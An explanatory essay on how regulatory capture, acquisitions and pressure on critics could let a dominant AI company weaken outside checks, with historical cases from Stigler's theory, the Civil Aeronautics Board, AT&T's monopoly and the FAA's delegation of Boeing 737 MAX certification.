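# How corporate takeovers, regulatory capture and pressure on critics could concentrate control of AI

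## What regulatory capture is and which checks a dominant AI company faces

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry turns public rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists, historians and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting, and in the past few years writers on AI policy have applied it to the companies that build general-purpose AI systems. A large company can weaken outside checks on its power by winning over a regulator, buying competitors or putting pressure on critics.

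A company is a dominant AI provider if its systems are so far ahead, or so widely relied on, that customers and governments lack a good substitute. Such a company is restrained by checks, which are people or bodies able to expose, stop or reverse what it does. The company can weaken each of them by ordinary corporate means. It can buy a rival or hire away the rival's staff, lobby a legislature, offer jobs to officials, sue a critic, or write an exit contract that keeps a former employee quiet. Most of these steps are lawful, and companies routinely take them for reasons unrelated to power over society. But a company that weakened enough of its checks could, without staging a coup or committing a crime, end up in control of a technology on which much of the economy and the state depend.

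The main checks, and what each can do to a company, are these:

- Rivals can take its customers and its engineers. They also give a government somewhere else to buy.
- Competition authorities can stop it from buying another company, or set conditions on the purchase, and can go to court to break up a monopoly.
- Safety regulators, where a law has created them, can demand tests and documents, impose fines and keep a product off the market.
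- Courts can award damages, order the company to end a practice and force it to hand over internal records. They can also overrule a regulator that has gone easy on it.
- Legislators can rewrite the rules, call executives to testify, and raise or cut a regulator's budget.
- Watchdogs, meaning the nonprofits, journalists and researchers who monitor companies and publish what they find, cannot compel anything. They supply facts to the people who can.
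- Employees often know of a problem first. They can object inside the company, refuse the work, resign, or warn a regulator or the press.

These checks depend on one another. A court needs somebody to bring a case, and a regulator needs a statute and a budget from the legislature. Opinions differ on which check deserves the most trust. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* for the courts, because the general law of fraud, injury and contract already reaches AI, while statutes written for a single technology tend to end up serving its biggest firms. However, courts mostly act after the harm is done. Dickinson's distrust of new statutes rests on an older argument about who shapes them.

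### Stigler's argument

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

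A rule that slightly raises the price of some service might move $300 million from 100 million consumers to three firms. Each consumer would lose $3, while each firm would gain $100 million. To fight the rule, a consumer would have to learn that it exists, work out what it costs, and write to a representative or join a campaign. The time alone would be worth more than $3, and one letter wouldn't change the result. But one firm could pay for a $60 million lobbying campaign without any help from the other two and still finish $40 million ahead. So the firms fight for the rule and the consumers ignore it, even though the consumers have nearly all the votes.

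The number of firms matters too. If the same $300 million were spread over 3,000 firms, each would gain $100,000, too little to justify financing the campaign alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that more compact groups organise more easily. The AI industry, with a handful of leading companies, is a compact group.

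Stigler argued that elections do not correct the imbalance, because people vote for a representative and not on each rule. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten determined efforts to elect someone else. The people who would lose a few dollars to each favour never form a bloc that could save the legislator's seat.

Stigler also argued that an industry with this much influence would not simply ask for cash, because newcomers would enter the industry to share it. Oil import quotas in the United States cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

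Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways relied on long hauls, for which trucks could not yet compete. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, as Stigler admitted.

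Stigler held that one should deduce a law's purpose from who gained by it. That inference is weak because every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss make this criticism at length in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first of Stigler's faults. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises, accepts Stigler's insight without treating it as absolute. American rules that require proof of a new drug's safety and effectiveness may do real good, but they cost so much to satisfy that large firms cope far better than small ones. The bank safety rules of 2010 had a similar side effect, as many small banks left the business. Because a rule can protect both the public and incumbents, it is hard to tell from the outcome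 alone whether capture occurred.

### How an industry wins over a regulator

In Stigler's version, an industry gets favorable regulation by offering politicians votes and money. Later writers added channels of influence that involve no payment, or none that anyone would call a bribe.

One is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the agencies that oversee it. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to avoid making enemies there, even if no company ever makes an offer. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left a little over a year later for a senior post at Comcast, which the Commission oversees. They call capture plausible in such cases but stress that this is far from proof. An official who sincerely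 agreed with the industry might have taken the same job.

Companies can also capture regulators through their control of information. A regulator has to understand a product before writing rules for it, and the product's maker usually understands it best. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe how companies can use that position to share facts selectively, withhold them, mislead regulators, or overwhelm an agency with more submissions than its staff can digest. Companies can also steer attention towards some problems and away from others, so that regulators come to use the industry's own measures of risk. Wei and colleagues still regard some industry participation as unavoidable and even desirable, particularly in AI, where governments need the expertise.

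Regulatory capture is hardest to observe when it works through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials give more weight to people they know, people they see as their own kind, and people of high standing. *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine 1981) reprints an anonymous regulator's sketch of how this begins. A man from Indianapolis is appointed to a commission, attends a round of farewell banquets and arrives in Washington feeling important. Within weeks he finds that nobody has heard of him except one group of "very personable, reasonable, knowledgeable, delightful human beings" who appreciate his worth and who work for the industry. No one in the story does anything improper, and the commissioner may never notice a change in his judgment.

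An industry can capture a regulator through fear as well as friendship. Carpenter and Moss include models in which a regulator would prefer to serve the public but holds back because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

### Keeping rivals out and keeping rules weak

Capture can tighten regulation or weaken it. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler had in mind, the industry obtains rules that keep new competitors out. In weakening capture, the industry gets rules removed, softened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and give an example from American mortgage lending, where two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

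In a later chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that weakening regulation is probably now considerably more common than attempts to expand it. One reason is that weakening is easier to organise. Every firm in an industry saves money when a costly rule disappears, whereas an entry barrier benefits some firms and harms others, which then object.

In AI, a licensing scheme that only the largest developers could afford to comply with might count as entry-barrier capture. A national law that cancelled state AI rules without comparable replacements might count as weakening capture. Wei and colleagues observe that most people who speak of regulatory capture in AI mean only capture through licensing, though the experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none.

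The remedy depends on the kind of capture. Removing a rule may help if an industry obtained it to keep out newcomers, but if the industry has weakened a safety rule, removing it would eliminate whatever protection is left. Carpenter and Moss add that the degree of capture matters as much as the kind. They call capture weak when industry influence has reduced a regulation's benefits but the public still gains from it on balance, and in that case they would repair the rule. They would scrap it only under strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread.

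### What it takes to prove capture

Accusations of capture are easy to make, and companies make them too, sometimes against rules they want to escape. Carpenter and Moss therefore set three requirements. The accuser must describe the public interest clearly enough that an opponent could show the description to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough, since an industry may profit from a rule by luck, by an official's mistake, or as a by-product of something that helps everyone.

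They illustrate the standard with a letter that scholars have quoted for decades. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come round to the railways' view as it aged. He thought it wise "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". The letter sets out a clear strategy, but it falls short of proving capture because it records what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission did.

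Wei and colleagues use a shorter definition for AI policy. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through identifiable mechanisms, of which they list 15. The two definitions agree in many cases. Under both, a bad policy that industry did not influence is not capture, nor is lobbying that leads to a good policy.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture differs from Wei and colleagues' in two ways that matter for AI. First, Carpenter and Moss look for a shift in regulation, which is hard to identify in a field with few existing rules, although they also allow a comparison with the rules that the public interest would recommend. Wei and colleagues count the absence of regulation itself, along with agencies that lack the money to enforce the rules they have. Second, Carpenter and Moss require that an industry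 knowingly push against the public interest. A company whose executives sincerely believed that light rules were best for everyone could meet Wei and colleagues' definition but not Carpenter and Moss's. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they think false alarms are the more common error. Both definitions also require agreement on what the public interest is, and the goals of AI regulation are in dispute.

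### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss say the US Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest to a full demonstration of regulatory capture. The five-member Board regulated the business side of interstate flying under a 1938 law, while safety was mainly the job of other agencies. An airline needed the Board's permission to fly between any two cities in different states, abandon a route, or change a fare. The carriers that already flew the main routes in 1938 received certificates more or less automatically, and the industry called them trunk airlines.

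Stigler reported in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since it was created. Yet passenger-miles on the airlines under the Board's control rose nearly 230-fold between 1939 and 1974.

Rasenberger (1975) argued the airlines' side in *Deregulation and Local Airline Service*, drawing on comments filed for eight smaller carriers. Rasenberger conceded that the Board had made no practice of admitting new trunks, with one important exception, Trans Caribbean Airlines, which won a route to Puerto Rico in 1957. But the Board had certified more than fifty other new airlines, including local, cargo and helicopter operators, and many of these competed with the trunks somewhere. This is a fair correction to the claim that no new airlines got in, but a limited one, because the trunks still carried about 88 percent of the certificated airlines' domestic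 traffic in 1974.

To show that this harmed the public, critics needed to know what fares would have been without the Board. The Board did not control airlines that flew within only one state, so critics could use their fares for comparison. Pacific Southwest Airlines and Air California flew only within California, and Southwest Airlines flew only within Texas. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) that all three competed with the Board's airlines on some routes, in the same or similar large aircraft, and often offered both lower fares and more frequent flights.

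GAO then built on earlier work by the economist Theodore Keeler, who had adjusted the trunk airlines' costs to match how the California carriers operated. It estimated that from 1969 to 1974 actual fares were 22 to 52 percent above what less regulated airlines would have charged, and that passengers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO warned against treating the figures as exact, and noted that with lower fares, flights would have been fuller and, on some routes, less frequent.

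Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, explains where the difference came from. Because the Board's airlines could not compete on price, they competed on service, with newer aircraft, better meals and frequent departures that left seats empty. Over the 12 years to 1965, the California carriers filled 71 percent of their seats, while the trunks filled 59 percent of their coach seats. In 1965, Pacific Southwest produced about twice as many seat-miles per employee as the trunk average. Jordan estimated that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent above the unregulated level.

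Yet the protected airlines were not especially profitable, and several lost money or disappeared in mergers. According to Jordan, much of the gain from protection went to flying half-empty planes, to wages that unions could push up because no cheaper rival could enter the market, and probably to higher aircraft prices. This complicates a simple Stiglerian reading, in which the industry captures the regulator and keeps the gains, because the trunk airlines spent much of the value of their protection from newcomers on competing with one another.

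Rasenberger defended regulation by pointing out that air fares rose 3.9 percent a year between 1964 and 1974, while consumer prices overall rose 4.7 percent, and that American fares were well below those on comparable routes in Western Europe. Neither comparison rebuts the California evidence, because better engines were lowering the cost of flying everywhere and European governments also restricted competition. By 1977 the Board itself had concluded that the existing form of regulation no longer served the public interest.

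The evidence for the three requirements varies. It is good on the public interest, fairly good on whether policy favoured the industry, and weak on whether the airlines were responsible for that policy. Donald Baker, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, testified in Senate hearings in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate. His opinion was informed, but he did not trace particular decisions to particular acts of the airlines, and Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the airlines' responsibility "remains elusive".

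A defender of the Board can also argue that it was obeying Congress, which is different from being captured. The statute told it to "foster sound economic conditions" in air transport, to prevent "destructive competitive practices", and to allow competition only "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of the system. Keeping newcomers away from established carriers was arguably consistent with those instructions.

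The objection has merit, but the same declaration also called for efficient service at reasonable charges, and the Board had wide discretion in balancing the two. In a 1975 case that Rasenberger cites, a federal appeals court held that the statute required the Board to admit competing carriers where traffic was sufficient. The industry's influence may have come earlier, when Congress wrote the law, and Carpenter and Moss's definition covers captured legislation as well as captured agencies. But that claim would still need evidence that the industry captured the legislation in 1938, and the fact that the law suited the airlines is not enough to prove it.

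Congress eventually ended the arrangement. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Board. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, the hearings were prompted by Board guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. The Board responded by setting up a review committee, which supported deregulation. The industry's unions and most of the major regulated airlines opposed reform, according to the introduction to a round table in the archive of the Cato Institute (1977). But the Airline Deregulation Act first passed the Senate by 83 votes to 9 and the House by 363 to 8. President Carter signed it in October 1978, and the Board closed in 1985.

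Under Stigler's theory, airline deregulation should not have happened, since a compact industry was defending a large benefit against millions of passengers who each had little to gain. Levine takes it as a reason to revive a modified version of the older view, in which Congress and its agencies try to serve the public, private interests sometimes mislead them, and mistakes tend to be discovered and corrected. Levine also sketches a way to save Stigler's theory, in which academic studies of regulation make its costs easier for voters to learn about, so that opposing a bad rule takes less effort than it used to. Both accounts fit the airline story, and both depend on someone being able to measure the harm. For the airlines, this was possible because the Board had no power to regulate a few carriers in California and Texas, and the correction still came forty years after the original law.

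## AT&T: buying rivals under a regulator's protection

Congress put the airlines under a regulator while the industry was still young, but American telephone companies competed openly for more than a decade before the largest of them, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), asked for regulation. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which combined local telephone companies, a long-distance network and an equipment maker, Western Electric. After Bell's basic patents ran out in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business. By 1907 they controlled about half of the country's telephones.

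### How Bell regained its monopoly

In many cities Bell and an independent ran rival exchanges with no line between them, an arrangement called dual service. A subscriber to one company could not call a subscriber to the other, so many businesses paid for two telephones. The independents argued that these businesses got good value, and Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, calls their case plausible. In Indianapolis a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a second company entered, a business could take both services for $94 and reach 21,000.

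Bell refused to connect its exchanges or long-distance lines to competitors, and the independents often refused too. But Bell did connect independents that stayed out of its territory, and between 1908 and 1912 it signed up many of them. This extended Bell's reach and further isolated the independents that still competed with it. The long-distance lines probably mattered less than one might expect, because about 95 percent of calls went to points within fifty miles, and a customer who needed to reach a distant city could walk to the Bell office and call from a booth. *The Telephone War*, an earlier dissertation by Mueller, attributes Bell's success to its nearly complete coverage within about 100 miles.

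Bell also bought competitors, some of which had been in financial trouble. The Central Home Telephone Company, Bell's main competitor in Kentucky, failed in 1907, and a committee of bankers took over and restored it. When the bankers offered to sell in 1910, Central Home had more subscribers than Bell and generally better equipment. But Kentucky's constitution banned mergers between competing telephone companies. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, advised local managers to keep the owners hoping for a sale, because otherwise they might compete harder or make legal and political trouble. Bell's unpopular lawsuits over local rates ended, the legislature proposed an exemption from the ban, and 63 percent of voters approved it in 1917. Bell bought the company in 1924.

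Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president in 1907, argued publicly for a single telephone company. He promoted "one system, one policy, universal service" in annual reports that AT&T sent to thousands of newspapers and opinion leaders. He used "universal service" to mean that any subscriber could call any other. The modern meaning, a telephone that every household can afford, came much later. A telephone is more useful when it reaches more people, so Vail held that dividing subscribers between two companies made the service worse for everyone. He wanted one company in each place, restrained by public regulation instead of competition.

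Many state utility commissions agreed. In 1912 a new company asked to serve the Ohio village of New Washington. It promised lower rates and had the village government's support, but the state commission turned it down. Mueller concludes that competition was still viable in many small towns when the commissions suppressed it.

### The Kingsbury Commitment and the Willis-Graham Act

By the end of 1913 AT&T faced lawsuits over rates or competition in almost every state. The federal government had brought an antitrust case in the Pacific Northwest, and two powerful congressmen were drafting a bill to nationalise long-distance lines. On December 19 Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general, promising that AT&T would give up its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing independent telephone companies, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges.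 These promises became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

The offer of long-distance connections was limited, and applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay a surcharge of ten cents a call, two to three times what state commissions usually set. Its subscribers could then call Bell subscribers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent took up the offer.

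The promise to stop buying competitors had more effect. It halted hundreds of negotiations and left rival exchanges in 1,864 communities. But the Justice Department soon allowed exceptions. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* reports that the department permitted a purchase in 1914 and, from 1917, generally let Bell buy an independent if Bell sold the same number of telephone connections elsewhere. In western New York, for example, Bell took Buffalo while the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Each side kept roughly as many telephones as before, but customers in all three cities lost their choice of company.

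To mark the letter's centenary, an FCC official called it a milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. Mueller sees it as only a pause on the way to monopoly, but he too considers it shrewd, because it deflected the antitrust threat while barely weakening Bell's position.

The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 ended the restriction by allowing competing telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) approved. Richard Olney had advised the railways to "utilize" the same commission in 1892. According to the Center for American Progress, a House committee reported that there was "nothing to be gained by local competition in the telephone business".

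The ICC rarely refused a purchase, approving at least 95 percent by either of two published counts. History of Computer Communications and Broadband Breakfast both report that it approved 271 of 274 between 1921 and 1934, while the Center for American Progress reports 223 of 234 by 1924. The first count implies three refusals and the second eleven, so they cannot both be right if they cover the same applications. The exact number is uncertain because of this discrepancy and because none of these sources is a scholarly study of the ICC's decisions.

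This approval rate is weak evidence of capture, because Congress had passed the law to allow such mergers and Bell usually secured local support before it asked for permission.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

In 1934 Congress moved federal oversight of telephones to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Bell's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators, barred customers from attaching equipment that Bell had not supplied. Because a filed tariff had legal force, regulation helped Bell keep other manufacturers out.

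The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. It had no electrical connection to the network. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 that Bell was stopping customers from using it, but the FCC sided with Bell. In November 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

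The Carterfone linked two-way radios to the telephone network through a cradle that passed sound to and from an ordinary handset. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on outside devices and allowed customers to attach any that did not harm the network. AT&T then required outside equipment to connect through a protective unit that it supplied. The FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards in the later 1970s.

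The FCC's Hush-A-Phone decision is better evidence of capture than the ICC's approvals, because it protected Bell against a product that posed no serious danger to the network. But the FCC later ruled against Bell in Carterfone, so if Bell had captured the agency, the capture did not last.

### The 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to open the equipment market by separating Western Electric from AT&T and splitting it into three competing companies. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and Bell's operating companies bought all their equipment from it.

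*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), drawing largely on a later congressional investigation, describes how AT&T avoided a breakup. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which had helped to develop radar in the Second World War and went on to run a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the department's support, AT&T got the antitrust case frozen during the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied to have the case dismissed, and the attorney general invited it to suggest concessions that would cause "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. The defense secretary wrote that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation", and the Justice Department eventually agreed to settle along the lines AT&T had proposed.

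The result was the consent decree of January 1956, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost any applicant and stay out of every business except telecommunications. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

Watzinger and colleagues used the freed patents to measure whether Bell's control of technology had held back other inventors. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often by 1949. They counted citations from other companies' later patents, since an inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming, to 1960, Bell's patents received 17 percent more citations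 than they would have without the decree. The increase was 32 percent among young, small companies and individual inventors, and 6 percent among everyone else.

General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, did not begin to cite them more. This suggests that other companies' citations did not rise simply because the patents covered fields that were about to take off.

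Almost none of the gain was in telecommunications. A manufacturer could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020, same title) also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

### MCI and the break-up

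MCI, a new long-distance company, carried calls between microwave towers, but it needed Bell's local lines to reach most customers. In 1971 regulators forced Bell to connect it. Competitors kept complaining of obstruction, and in November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again. The department alleged that Bell had kept rival long-distance companies off its local networks, refused to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and steered its purchases to Western Electric.

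AT&T used its history of regulation as a defence. According to History of Computer Communications, the company planned to contest the antitrust suit's legality, delay the case and seek help from Congress. Its lawyers argued that the 1956 decree had already approved its structure, and that the court lacked jurisdiction because the same issues were before the FCC. The judge rejected the first argument and asked the FCC about the second. The FCC did not file its answer until the last day of 1975.

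The trial began in 1981. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, as did others in the Reagan administration, but this time William Baxter, the Justice Department official in charge, held out. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. On January 1, 1984, they became seven separate regional companies, which had to offer every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

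Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs and slow the whole industry. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, sorted American inventors' patents into narrow technology groups and compared groups in which Bell had been active before the lawsuit with related groups in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets moved together until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 percent higher than the comparison implied (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

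Companies facing new competition may patent more of their inventions without inventing more. So Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, which rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. Patenting still rose by 16 percent when they excluded software and data technology, so a boom in those fields does not explain the result.

The study also estimates the effect on Bell itself by comparing it with a composite of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, based on their patent counts. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the composite implied, a shortfall equal to 24 percent of Bell's earlier average. But a similar comparison showed an increase in their most heavily cited patents. These estimates are less secure than the industry-wide one. IBM makes up nearly half of the composite for total patents, and the government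 dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, which may have changed IBM's behaviour too.

The break-up also gave other manufacturers the customers they had lacked after 1956. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

### Capture or natural monopoly?

AT&T's defenders can argue that telephony was a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. If so, and if the public wanted a single system, regulators who protected AT&T were doing their job.

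Many customers wanted a single system. Business associations in New York and Chicago opposed letting in a second telephone company. In Buffalo, subscribers gradually moved from the independent company to Bell, even after the independent installed automatic switching and advertised its lower rates. In nearby Jamestown, where the independent was larger, it gained subscribers. People were evidently joining the bigger network, whoever owned it. Mueller therefore doubts that Bell's aggression explains the monopoly. Strong independents had survived in major cities. Governments could legally have stopped the mergers, but voters and city councils usually supported them.

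However, the companies could have given customers a single network without a single owner by connecting their exchanges. In June 1915 Los Angeles voters backed compulsory connection by 63,194 to 14,921. But a year earlier a city engineer, whom all sides considered impartial, had estimated that a switching centre to join the two systems would cost about $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, around a third of the companies' combined revenue. The engineer recommended a merger, and the city later forced one by refusing to renew Bell's franchise.

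Mueller argues from company letters that Bell withheld connection from rivals as a bargaining tool, and would grant it only in return for a merger that let Bell raise rates. The mergers didn't produce the savings that a natural monopoly should. Bell often could not use much of the equipment it bought, and rates typically went up for both the largest and the smallest customers. Public support also came more slowly than Vail's account suggests. Between 1909 and 1911, bills to permit telephone mergers failed in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio, and Nebraska's governor vetoed another.

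Even if one set of local wires was cheapest, that would not justify a monopoly in telephone equipment or long-distance calls. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, so it is hard to believe that only one company could make it efficiently.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of capture before 1921 is therefore mixed. AT&T campaigned for a regulated monopoly, but much of the public came to want a unified service for its own reasons. The evidence is stronger for the 1956 decree, where the government let AT&T propose the terms of its settlement and a congressional committee later published the record. AT&T's most useful ally in that case was the Defense Department, which had no role in regulating telephones but relied on Bell Labs for weapons research.

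## Boeing and the FAA: safety approval delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether aircraft in the United States are safe to fly, but it lets employees of the companies it regulates carry out much of the approval process on its behalf. It relies on these companies even more directly than the Defense Department relied on AT&T. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators began to ask how the FAA had approved the aircraft.

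Much of what the public knows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

### Why Boeing employees work for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work to private engineers for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The agency has too few staff to check every part of an airliner, and the people who designed a part usually understand it best. In principle, the FAA delegates routine items and itself reviews anything new or critical to safety.

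Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that delegates authority to the company itself. Boeing came to appoint, pay and supervise about 1,500 "authorized representatives" who acted for the FAA. They dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers, an arrangement meant to reduce the number of enquiries the agency had to answer. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the FAA's appointees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check had gone.

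A 2012 law then required the FAA to work with industry on complaints about slow and inconsistent certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing official co-chaired the committee that advised the FAA on how to do this, and the FAA responded by expanding delegation, among other changes. A 2018 law required a new FAA office to make delegation more consistent, but the MAX was already flying by then.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Three unions representing FAA staff objected in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the aircraft. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with a large financial stake to always judge its own compliance correctly.

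### How MCAS passed through certification

The MAX updated a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and Boeing was in a hurry to match a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

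Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. If the FAA required such training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX it delivered. Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discounts could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

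In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule had required it to share the documents.

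In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorized representative, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to this.

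Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed that MCAS existed and that it was technically part of speed trim. But an international panel of aviation authorities, which reviewed the certification for the FAA, concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the agency in fragments. The panel believed that FAA engineers with the full details would probably have demanded a closer study and seen that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

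Boeing also changed MCAS after first describing it. The original version worked only at high speed and in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. When test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two senior managers approved the change on the morning of March 30, 2016. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. FAA test pilots in another office did learn of the change but did not pass it on.

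MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Birds and ground equipment had damaged many such sensors over the years. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force refuelling tanker, which used at least two sensors, activated once rather than repeatedly, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. After increasing the MAX version's power, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures.

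The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two of the main safety assessments covering MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

### The crashes and the FAA's estimate

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than twenty times after take-off from Jakarta. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. It had nearly crashed in the same way the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this fix in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

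The first warnings that Boeing and the FAA sent to pilots did not mention MCAS by name. The FAA had named it in a draft but then deleted the reference. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

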